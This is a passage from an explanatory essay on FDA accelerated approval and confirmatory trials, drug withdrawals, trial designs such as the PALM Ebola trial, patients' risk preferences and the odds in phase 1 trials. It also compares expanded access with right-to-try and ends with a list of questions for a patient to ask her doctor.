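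| Source | Approvals from | Full approval | Withdrawn | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronnebaum | 1992–2025 | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Friends of Cancer Research | 1992–2024 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| *Predictors of withdrawal* (cancer only) | 1992–2022 | 61% | 19% | 20% |

About four in five of the resolved cases ended in full approval. The share will probably be lower among unresolved cases, because drugs with disappointing results tend to take longer. By Ronnebaum's count, 8% of all accelerated approvals ended because the drug showed no benefit, 3% because nobody ran the trial, and 2% because of safety problems.

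Full approval doesn't always mean patients live longer or feel better. Of 46 accelerated cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, 63% became full approvals but only 43% showed a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*. Many of the full approvals relied on the time until the cancer progressed, which is a surrogate for survival.

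Early access has still helped many people. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2022, accelerated approval of cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life for 911,000 patients, an average of about three and a half months each. The average doesn't show how the gain was divided, and a few very good drugs may account for most of it.

Confirmation seems to be getting faster. Ronnebaum found that the median time to full approval fell from 45.9 months in 1992–2014 to 33.6 months in 2015–2025. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop from 4.3 years to 2.3 years for cancer drugs.

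Part of the improvement may not be real, because such a median leaves out the slowest recent drugs. A drug that got accelerated approval in 2023, for example, counts only if it has already won full approval. For drugs approved from 2021 to 2025, companies planned to take a median of 47 months to finish the required trials, which suggests longer waits.

Many companies also miss their deadlines for follow-up trials. RAPS describes a study of 177 such trials, for drugs approved between 2012 and 2021, in which 54% were late. Outside cancer, the median planned time from accelerated approval to submitting the confirmatory trial is 4.6 years, according to AJMC. For a drug like the woman's, that would be too long even if the trial finished on schedule.

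### Taking a drug off the market

The value of a confirmatory trial depends on what happens when a drug fails it. If the drug passes, patients keep taking it, so the time that matters most is how long a bad drug stays in use. For cancer drugs, the median time from accelerated approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years, but a quarter of withdrawals took more than 7.6 years, and these slow cases do most of the harm. If the woman's drug were useless or harmful, 1,000 patients would together lose the equivalent of about 180 years of life for each extra year it stayed on the market.

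Approval was once rarely withdrawn for drugs that treat diseases other than cancer. Between 1992 and 2018, nine confirmatory trials of these drugs failed to show a benefit, but only one of the approvals ended because of a failed trial, more than 11 years after it began.

Companies usually withdraw a drug that fails its confirmatory trial when the FDA asks them to. AMX0035's maker withdrew it within weeks of the PHOENIX result. The drug was on sale for only about two years because that trial was well under way when the FDA approved it. Three companies have fought the FDA's proposals to end accelerated approvals. The dispute over Avastin's use in breast cancer took 11 months, and the one over Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, took 30. Congress then gave the FDA a faster procedure, and withdrawing Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, took seven months.

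The FDA doesn't always act on a failed trial. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. In its confirmatory trial, treated patients gained 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and those on placebo gained 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA gave it full approval for patients who could walk and accelerated approval for those who couldn't, partly because some secondary measures had improved and families considered those improvements important. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that the company stop shipping the therapy, then allowed shipments to resume for patients who can still walk.

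Each of these decisions is defensible, but they weaken the case for approving early. That case depends on officials acting on bad results after approval. When families want a drug and have few alternatives, this can be as hard as refusing approval would have been.

### Deadlines and licences that expire

Since 2023, US law has let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a trial generally counts as under way only if it has started enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date that doesn't leave the drug's benefit unconfirmed for longer than necessary, and the sponsor's progress and plans give good reason to expect it to finish on time.

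If recruitment is likely to be very difficult once the drug is on sale, the agency may require full enrolment before approval. It can also set enrolment targets, and companies must report their progress about every 180 days. A company that doesn't pursue the trial diligently can lose the approval through the faster withdrawal procedure.

For some rare diseases, the agency may let the trial start later, or accept a non-randomised trial if the disease follows a predictable course. But according to RAPS, it would not grant accelerated approval if no adequate trial were feasible. For the very rarest diseases, the only options could then be traditional approval on thin evidence or no approval.

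An American accelerated approval lasts until someone ends it, while Europe's conditional authorisation must be renewed every year. To get the European authorisation, a company must show that the drug meets an unmet need, that its benefits outweigh its risks, that the company can probably supply the missing data, and that having the drug now is worth the risk of not having those data yet. At each renewal, regulators review the drug's benefits and risks and the company's progress on its studies. If the full data are favourable, the drug can move to a standard authorisation.

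Requiring annual renewal doesn't guarantee that a drug will be withdrawn quickly. Ataluren, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received a conditional authorisation in 2014. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee first recommended against renewing it in 2023, and the European Commission didn't end the authorisation until March 2025, almost 11 years after granting it.

One reason is that the threat to let a licence expire is hard to carry out. Suppose a regulator gives the woman's drug a three-year licence and the company hasn't finished the trial before it expires. If nobody has learned anything new, the drug still has an expected benefit of 1.8 months, so refusing to renew would harm patients on average. A company that foresees this has less reason to meet the deadline.

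A late trial can be evidence against a drug if companies tend to delay the trials they expect to fail. In this example, the drug has a 70% chance of not helping. Suppose delay is twice as likely if it doesn't help. After a missed deadline, the chance that it doesn't help rises to 82%, and the expected benefit falls to about 0.2 months. The regulator could then refuse renewal with little expected loss to patients. Other penalties, such as fines or a lower price until the trial ends, would put pressure on the company without taking the drug away.

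Manski's proposal to approve a drug for only some patients would also limit the harm while a trial continues. More people would have to join the trial to get the drug than if it were approved for everyone.

### Getting answers sooner

Faster trials shorten the time in which a regulator must either approve an unproven drug or make dying patients wait for more evidence. Platform trials save time by testing several drugs at once. The HEALEY trial for ALS began with four drugs and followed about 160 patients per drug for 24 weeks. If 40 patients in each group of 160 get a placebo, researchers can compare each drug's 120 treated patients with all 160 placebo patients. Four separate trials, each with 120 patients on the drug and 120 on placebo, would need 960 people instead of 640, and each person would have a one-in-two chance of getting the placebo instead of one in four.

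Cho and colleagues cite a simulation in which a platform trial reached decisions in about 76% less time than ten trials run one after another, and cost a median of 37% less. Much of the time saved comes from testing drugs in parallel, so a platform trial would save less time compared with separate trials run at the same time.

Trials can also stop as soon as further data aren't worth the delay. At each check, researchers compare the expected improvement in the final decision with the harm to patients still waiting or taking the worse treatment. Sokolova and colleagues describe a breast cancer trial that planned for up to 1,800 patients but stopped enrolling at 633 because researchers could already predict the answer well enough. In their own simulations, the stopping rule with the highest expected value needed only 14 to 26 patients per group, compared with 42 to 100 for other designs. But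 it was much more likely to miss a real benefit. That risk may be acceptable if the disease is so rare that a larger trial would never finish, but a regulator shouldn't treat failure in such a trial as strong evidence against a drug.

### Random access in an epidemic

Ebola often kills within two weeks, so a trial can produce results in months. During the 2018–2020 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, doctors first gave patients several unproven drugs under an emergency protocol, without random assignment. In November 2018, researchers began the PALM trial, in which they randomly assigned every participant to one of these drugs, along with standard care.

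The comparison drug in PALM was ZMapp, a mixture of antibodies. An earlier trial in 72 patients had found a 91% chance that ZMapp saved lives, below the 97.5% the trial's planners required. PALM compared ZMapp with the antiviral remdesivir and the antibody MAb114, and later added a second antibody mixture, REGN-EB3.

| Drug | Patients | Deaths within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| ZMapp | 169 | 84 (50%) |
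| Remdesivir | 175 | 93 (53%) |
| MAb114 | 174 | 61 (35%) |
| REGN-EB3 | 155 | 52 (34%) |

Among the ZMapp patients who joined after REGN-EB3 was added, 51% died. In August 2019, an independent board reviewed the first 499 patients and recommended stopping random assignment. Later patients got one of the two better drugs, both of which the FDA approved in 2020.

If doctors had given everyone ZMapp as the standard treatment, based on the earlier evidence, about 50 more people in this trial would probably have died. Random assignment gave about half the participants a better drug before anyone knew which drugs were better. It also gave everyone a chance at a promising treatment, which made the trial easier to accept than one with a placebo.

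Because PALM had no group on standard care alone, it couldn't show whether adding ZMapp or remdesivir was better than that care by itself. PALM is also an optimistic model for slower diseases such as ALS, where researchers may need a year or more to see a difference in survival, and patients may meanwhile see others getting a drug they want. But when a company can make only enough of a drug for some patients, a lottery is a fair way to share it, and researchers can turn the lottery into a trial by following everyone who entered.

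### New rules for rare diseases

The FDA has begun to change its approach to diseases for which ordinary trials are impractical. In September 2025 it introduced its Rare Disease Evidence Principles, which let companies rely on less clinical data (Barrie, 2025, *FDA creates new pathway for rare disease drugs, analysts unconvinced*).

The FDA has also drafted a "plausible mechanism" framework for treatments made for one patient or a few, such as gene editing that corrects a single family's mutation. GRIP's *FDA announces new regulatory framework for ultra-rare disease therapies* reports that the draft covers diseases affecting fewer than one person in 50,000. If only one person will ever need a treatment, nobody can run a confirmatory trial of it. Approval therefore has to rest largely on evidence that the treatment corrects the known cause of the disease and that the patient does better than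 the disease's usual course would predict.

Researchers can still learn by treating a series of patients, each with a different version of the same technology. If the method has a 50% chance of being sound, and a sound method helps 80% of patients while 10% would improve anyway, two successes in a row raise the chance that it is sound to 98%. This works only if doctors also report failures, and if the versions are similar enough that success with one mutation predicts success with another.

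On 14 October 2026 the FDA (2026) launched the Rare Disease Framework Initiative, which is supposed to match the evidence the agency requires to each disease, type of product and number of available patients. The agency published a white paper and held a public meeting two weeks later. In November, Diamantas wrote in FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026) that 75 members of the rare disease community had given feedback and that the agency wanted its reviewers to consult more outside experts on how particular diseases progress. He promised fewer delays and the highest standards of safety and effectiveness. Those aims can conflict unless the new framework also ensures that studies are done after approval. The agency was still designing the framework when Brenner took over in December.

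## The patient's own decision

A regulator choosing for thousands of patients can reasonably go by the average result. A patient has only one life, and she may care about more than its expected length. If her daughter is getting married in nine months, she may want above all to live that long. If she has a small child, she may want the best chance of being alive in five years.

The table compares two imaginary treatments with the same average survival. On the steady treatment, everyone lives for 12 months. On the gamble, 90% of patients live for 6 months and 10% live for 66 months.

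| | Steady treatment | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival | 12 months | 12 months |
| Median survival | 12 months | 6 months |
| Chance of living nine months | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of living five years | 0% | 10% |

The bride's mother should choose the steady treatment, while the mother of the small child may well prefer the gamble, and neither is making a mistake. A regulator who compared only medians would reject the gamble, and one who compared only averages would see no difference between the two treatments.

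Some real drugs resemble the gamble. *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors* (Zaim, Redekop and Uyl-de Groot, 2023) describes a trial of the immunotherapy nivolumab in advanced lung cancer. Median survival was 9.2 months with nivolumab and 6.0 months with chemotherapy. After two years, 24% of the nivolumab patients were alive, compared with the 16% expected from a 9.2-month median if the death rate had been constant.

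### What patients choose

Many cancer patients say they would take a gamble like this. The economist Darius Lakdawalla and his colleagues asked 150 of them to choose between two treatments with the same average survival. One gave everyone the same survival time, while the other gave a few people much longer. Healio's *Survey* (2012) reports that 77% chose the gamble. In the breast cancer version, 83% chose a 10% chance of living at least four years over a guaranteed 18 months. In the melanoma version, seven in ten chose a 20% chance of living at least four and a half years over a guaranteed two.

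The breast cancer gamble is less risky than it sounds. If 10% of patients live for exactly four years, the other 90% must live for an average of 14.7 months to keep the overall average at 18, so they would lose about three months on average. USC Schaeffer Center's *Innovation in Cost Cutting Measures* (2026) describes a much riskier choice in the same survey, between a certain 18 months and a 50/50 chance of three extra years or none. Someone who would risk three months might not risk everything, so it matters which gamble the 77% had in mind.

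Researchers can measure the strength of this preference with threshold questions, which change the offer until the person has no preference. Zaim and colleagues describe a 2017 study that used this method with 84 lung cancer patients and 96 doctors. Participants chose between a treatment with variable survival, averaging 30 months, and one on which everyone lived for the same fixed time. The researchers adjusted the fixed time after each answer and stopped when the person considered the treatments equally good or had answered ten questions.

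On average, patients preferred the variable treatment unless the fixed one offered at least 41.6 months of survival. They would give up more than a quarter of a guaranteed survival time for a chance of living much longer. The doctors' figure was 29 months, so they were nearly indifferent between two treatments with the same average survival. A doctor who recommends what he would choose for himself may therefore recommend the wrong treatment for his patient.

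These answers fit the certainty-equivalent formula used earlier for a cautious regulator, but with a β of −0.39. A patient with that β would consider the gamble in the table as good as 15.4 months for certain, while a cautious patient with a β of 0.5 would consider it as good as 9.1 months.

The difference could determine whether the woman in the earlier example takes her drug. Its expected net benefit was zero on the more pessimistic estimates. If she treats each possible average as her own survival and has the same taste for risk as the lung cancer patients, taking the drug is worth 12.5 months to her, and not taking it is worth 12. She should take it, even though a regulator who counted only average survival would be indifferent.

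One explanation comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. It predicts that people take more risks when every option leaves them worse off than they expected. To someone who expected to live another 30 years, both 12 months and 18 months are terrible losses, and only surviving for many years would come close to what she expected.

### When hope costs too much

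In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between treatments that differ in several ways, and researchers estimate how much each feature influenced the choices. In *Valuing Hope with Cancer Treatments Independent of Survival Gains* (Reed, Yang and colleagues, 2021), 200 people with cancer or a history of it each made ten such choices. The treatments offered a 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% chance of living ten years, and differed in cost and in the patient's state of health.

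When average survival was the same, people preferred a 10% chance of surviving ten years to no chance, and valued it at about $12,400. They valued a 5% chance at about $6,000, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. But they showed no clear preference for a 20% chance over no chance.

If average survival stays at three years, a larger chance of living for ten years means less time for the other patients. If 10% of patients live for ten years, the others live for 2.2 years on average. If 20% do, the others live for only 1.25 years on average. At some point, the extra chance of living for ten years is not worth the shorter survival that patients can otherwise expect.

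Reed and colleagues also found four groups of people with distinct preferences. *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness* cites another study that found three groups of adults with cancer: those who wanted a longer life, those who wanted palliative care, and those willing to trade length of life against its quality. The average preference in a study may therefore describe few of its participants.

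Simple opinion questions are less useful, because people can agree with two incompatible goals. In *Patient motivations surrounding participation in phase I and phase II clinical trials*, a small study from 2005, 27 of 38 cancer patients strongly agreed that living as long as possible was the most important thing. 23 strongly agreed that they would rather have a shorter life of better quality, so at least 12 must have strongly agreed with both.

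Choice experiments avoid that problem, but the choices are still hypothetical. Someone who accepts an uncertain treatment in a questionnaire might refuse it in a hospital, or the reverse. Zaim and colleagues consider the published evidence on patients' preference for uncertain treatments "not strong".

### Using preferences to set an approval threshold

Regulators could use these measurements in the decision analysis described earlier, which bases the approval threshold on the harm of each kind of mistake. Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues tried this with a choice experiment in people with heart failure (*Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, 2023). They imagined a device that, if it works, gives an extra year of life with marked limits on physical activity. It also adds a 0.5% risk of death within 30 days and a 10% risk of complications.

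The average patient would only just accept that exchange. The results imply that the two risks cancelled out 78% of the value of the extra year, so a device that added less than about nine months would not have been worth having. Complications accounted for most of that loss, and the risk of death for only about a tenth. If the same pattern holds at higher risks, patients would have accepted up to about a 1.8% risk of death.

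For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best threshold was 3.2%, slightly looser than the usual 2.5%. It was looser even though these patients considered approving a useless device 3.5 times as bad as rejecting a good one, because the usual threshold would be best in this trial only if they considered it about 4.7 times as bad.

Patients again disagreed in ways the average doesn't show. For the patients most willing to take risks, many of whom already had a heart device, the best threshold was 9.4%. The most cautious group would not want the device even if it worked, so the trial had no purpose for them. Approval could serve both groups, since cautious patients can refuse the device, but only if doctors explain the risks and don't treat approval as a recommendation.

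The analysis assumes a 50% chance that the device works. If the chance were 20%, the best threshold for the average patient would fall to about 1%. Device makers also paid for much of the work and employed several of the researchers, so a regulator should repeat the survey independently before relying on it.

### The odds in a first trial

Choosing a treatment that is unlikely to work is reasonable only if patients know the odds. Phase 1 cancer trials include the first tests of new drugs in people, and most participants have run out of standard treatments. *Proportion of patients in phase 2 oncology trials receiving treatments*, by Ouimet, Fodor and colleagues, cites studies in which tumours shrank by a set amount in 3.8% to 13.2% of phase 1 patients. Life-threatening side effects occurred in 10% to 19%.

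The ASCO Post's *Analysis of Outcomes in NCI-Sponsored Phase I Trials in Solid Tumors* reports that response rates nearly doubled between 2000 and 2019 in trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. Among 13,847 patients in those trials, 0.7% died from the treatment, and that risk didn't change over time, according to Healio's *Response rates nearly double in phase 1 trials of cancer therapies* (2023). A smaller study, *Outcomes Among Racial and Ethnic Minority Patients With Advanced Cancers*, found a similar death rate of 0.9%.

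These averages may be too optimistic for a completely new drug, because 69% of the institute's trials tested combinations of drugs. In its trials from 1991 to 2002, the response rate was 10.6% overall but only 4.8% for drugs nobody had taken before, according to *Barriers in phase I cancer clinical trials referrals and enrollment*. Response rates also vary by type of cancer. In *Contemporary Characteristics and Outcomes of Pediatric Oncology Patients*, 54% of children with blood cancers responded in their first phase 1 trial, compared with 19% of those with solid tumours outside the brain.

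For a patient with 12 months to live, a 0.7% risk of immediate death shortens life by less than three days on average. Side effects and hospital visits will usually be a greater burden. Suppose she considers them as bad as losing a month, and the drug helps only patients who respond. With a 10% response rate, a response would have to add more than 10 months on average to make the trial worthwhile for her. With a 4.8% rate, it would have to add more than about 21 months.

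A response doesn't always lengthen life, so researchers have also counted how many trial patients got a drug that was later approved. According to an abstract on cancer.fr, 386 of 32,582 patients in phase 1 cancer trials (1.2%) received a treatment that the FDA went on to approve for their cancer at a dose used in the trial. Ouimet and colleagues found that the figure for phase 2 was 16.2%, or 9.3% counting only approved treatments with a substantial benefit.

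These percentages aren't a patient's chances of being helped, because some patients don't respond to a good drug and a few respond to a drug that fails in everyone else. The percentages also come from trials that began between 2005 and 2015, so patients joining a trial now may have different odds.

### Hope and overestimation

Patients often expect much more than this. In the 2005 study of phase 1 and 2 patients, 33 of 38 (87%) rated their chance of personal benefit highly. All of the patients with no previous chemotherapy had positive expectations, compared with 78% of those who had received it. The study is small and old, and some patients may have been expressing hope rather than a belief that the drug would probably work.

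Overestimating a drug's chance of working harms a patient only when it changes her decision. Suppose she thinks a drug has a 50% chance of working when the true chance is 10%. If her break-even chance is 8%, she should take it anyway. If it is 14%, she will take a drug she would have refused had she known the odds.

Listing the risks on a consent form may not be enough to make patients consider them. For *Consent revisited* (2015), Tarrant, Jackson and colleagues interviewed 38 women who had joined a trial of antibiotics during pregnancy. The official leaflet had warned of possible risks, but only three remembered considering that the treatment might do harm. Most had decided quickly, in hospital, while frightened or in pain. They assumed doctors wouldn't offer anything dangerous.

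A later study linked the antibiotics to a small increase in cerebral palsy among some of the children. About a quarter of the women reacted badly to the news, and some felt guilty or betrayed. Patients with a fatal disease may think harder about risk, but they also often have to decide while frightened and dependent on the doctor offering the drug.

Clear numbers probably help patients decide. Djulbegovic and Hozo (2012), in *When is it rational to participate in a clinical trial?*, cite research in which fewer than 3% of patients would let chance decide their treatment if one option had more than an 80% probability of being better, so people can evidently use a probability when they get one. But HealthDay's *One in Six Patients in Phase 2 Cancer Trials Receive Drug* reports that many educational materials offer patients the chance to receive "tomorrow's treatments" without saying how often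 that happens. Better materials would say that about five in six patients in phase 2 cancer trials don't receive a treatment that is later approved for their disease. It is less clear whether this would change many decisions, since one in six may seem like good odds to someone with no other treatment left.

### Three ways to get an unapproved drug

A patient who wants an unapproved drug can join a trial, or ask for it through expanded access or right-to-try.

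| | Clinical trial | Expanded access | Right-to-try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | FDA and an ethics board | FDA and an ethics board | None required |
| Price of the drug | Usually free | Free, or at cost with FDA permission | Free, or at cost |
| Known use | 25,002 people in a sample of 400 phase 2 cancer trials | 2,261 single-patient requests allowed in fiscal year 2023 | 5 drugs in 2024, number of patients unknown |
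| What researchers learn | Whether the drug works, if the trial is large and well designed | Mostly about safety | Very little |

Patients may also have to pay for hospital care, scans and travel on any of these routes.

The FDA rarely turns down a request for expanded access. It allowed 17,806 of 17,964 single-patient requests, or 99%, from fiscal years 2019 to 2023, according to its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. More than half of those requests came in 2020, the year the COVID-19 pandemic began. The FDA received between about 1,800 and 2,400 in each of the other years. The total excludes larger programmes, in which one application can cover many patients.

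The 99% also leaves out patients whose requests never reached the FDA. Doctors normally need the company's agreement before they apply, and companies refuse much more often than the agency does, according to a former FDA official quoted in FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026).

Far fewer people seem to use right-to-try. In a survey of 238 cancer doctors, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% right-to-try. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs used under right-to-try from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. The agency didn't use patients' outcomes from any of them when reviewing an application for approval. President Trump has said the law saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this.

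Companies that hope to win FDA approval later have little reason to avoid the agency. The FDA has confidential safety data from other trials and can require a change to the treatment plan before a patient takes the drug. Citeline's *FDA clarifies expanded access and transparency obligations* notes that results from expanded access rarely change approval decisions but can add to what is known about safety.

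### The argument from autonomy

Supporters of wider access argue that the decision belongs to the patient. She will bear the consequences, and only she knows how she values a small chance of several more years. The law already lets adults refuse treatment that would save them, so it seems inconsistent to stop them from taking a risk in order to live. If a company is willing to supply the drug, supporters see no good reason for the government to intervene.

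The preference studies support part of this argument. Patients differ so much that any single rule will be wrong for many of them, and their doctors may not share their attitude to risk. A patient can accept poor odds without being confused or believing that she has nothing to lose.

But a choice reflects her values only if she has a fair idea of the odds. Nobody has complete information about a drug in its first trial, but she should at least know what the company and the FDA know. This is a reason to keep FDA review, because the agency may know of a danger that her doctor hasn't heard of. The review takes little time. The simplified form takes about 45 minutes to complete, and from 2010 to 2015 the median time for a decision on a non-emergency request was four days. The FDA usually approved emergency requests immediately, by phone.

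Desperate patients are also easy to exploit. A company could charge them for a drug it has little intention of testing properly. Limiting the price to the cost of supplying the drug removes much of the incentive to do this, but clinics can still profit from the care they provide with it.

Trials pose some of the same danger, because their main purpose is to help future patients. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics Preceding Approval* estimates that more than 12,000 people take part in trials for each cancer drug that is approved. Many of them are glad to help others, but a researcher who needs volunteers has a reason to make the drug sound promising.

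Djulbegovic and Hozo modelled this conflict as a game. The patient decides whether to trust the researcher, who can either offer a fair randomised trial or push a favoured drug outside it. If the researcher abuses her trust, the model counts the patient's regret and the researcher's guilt as losses. Joining a trial served both their interests in only 19% of simulated cases. That figure depends on values supplied by eight researchers, who also guessed what patients would want, so it is weak evidence of how often exploitation happens. The model is more useful for showing that a researcher who strongly believes in a drug has more reason to bypass the trial.

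Wider access can also slow the trials that future patients depend on, especially in rare diseases. Both expanded access and right-to-try are meant for people who can't join a trial, which limits this effect. Refusing them access would do little to speed up research.

Right-to-try removes a government barrier, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a drug, because the company can still refuse. Cato Institute's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can’t They Use It?*, by a supporter of the idea, says the law has led to only a handful of uses each year. A company may have too little of the drug, or worry that deaths among very sick patients will harm its reputation. Forcing it to supply everyone could use up doses needed for a trial, or bankrupt a small firm. It would be more reasonable to require companies to publish their criteria for granting requests and, when they can treat only some patients,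 to choose among them by lottery.

Autonomy is a strong reason to let an informed patient take a treatment whose risks outweigh its likely benefits, but it does little to justify bypassing the FDA, because the agency almost never blocks her choice.

The argument is even weaker for people who aren't dying, because they have far more life to lose from a fatal side effect. Since July 2026, Montana has let companies offer experimental treatments to patients without a terminal diagnosis, and MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reported the first approval in September. WKNO's *Montana takes next step to be an experimental health hub* (2026) reports that many experts fear serious harm to patients' health.

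A bill in Congress stays closer to the original purpose. It would give people with life-threatening or severely debilitating diseases access to experimental treatments designed for them individually, if no approved option remains (Rossmann 2026, *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill*). Few if any other patients will have taken such a treatment, so informed consent would be especially difficult.

### Questions for the patient and doctor

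A patient and doctor can use these questions to find out whether a particular drug is a good bet for her:

- **How long do people like me live from this point with the best available care?** Survival from diagnosis can mislead someone who has already had the disease for two years.
- **How many people have taken this drug at the dose I would get, and what happened to all of them?** The answer should include those who dropped out. If none of 50 patients had a certain harm, its true rate could still be about 6%.
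- **Did the drug help people live longer or feel better, or did it only change a scan or blood test?** If it did only the latter, ask how often that change has led to a real benefit with similar drugs.
- **What share of patients did very well?** A median can't answer this, so ask to see the whole survival curve and how many people were still being followed at the end of it.
- **How likely is it to work, and where does that number come from?** Ask what the estimate would be if the drug did only as well as similar ones have done.
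- **What will it cost me in time, symptoms and money?** Count days in hospital and travel, and ask who pays if the drug injures me.
- **What would I give up by taking it?** It might rule out a better trial later, or be impossible to stop once it has begun.
- **What result would make us stop, and when will we check?** It is easier to agree on this before treatment than after weeks of hoping.
- **Would you take it in my place, and why?** The doctor may simply have a different attitude to risk. Ask too whether he or his hospital earns anything if I say yes.
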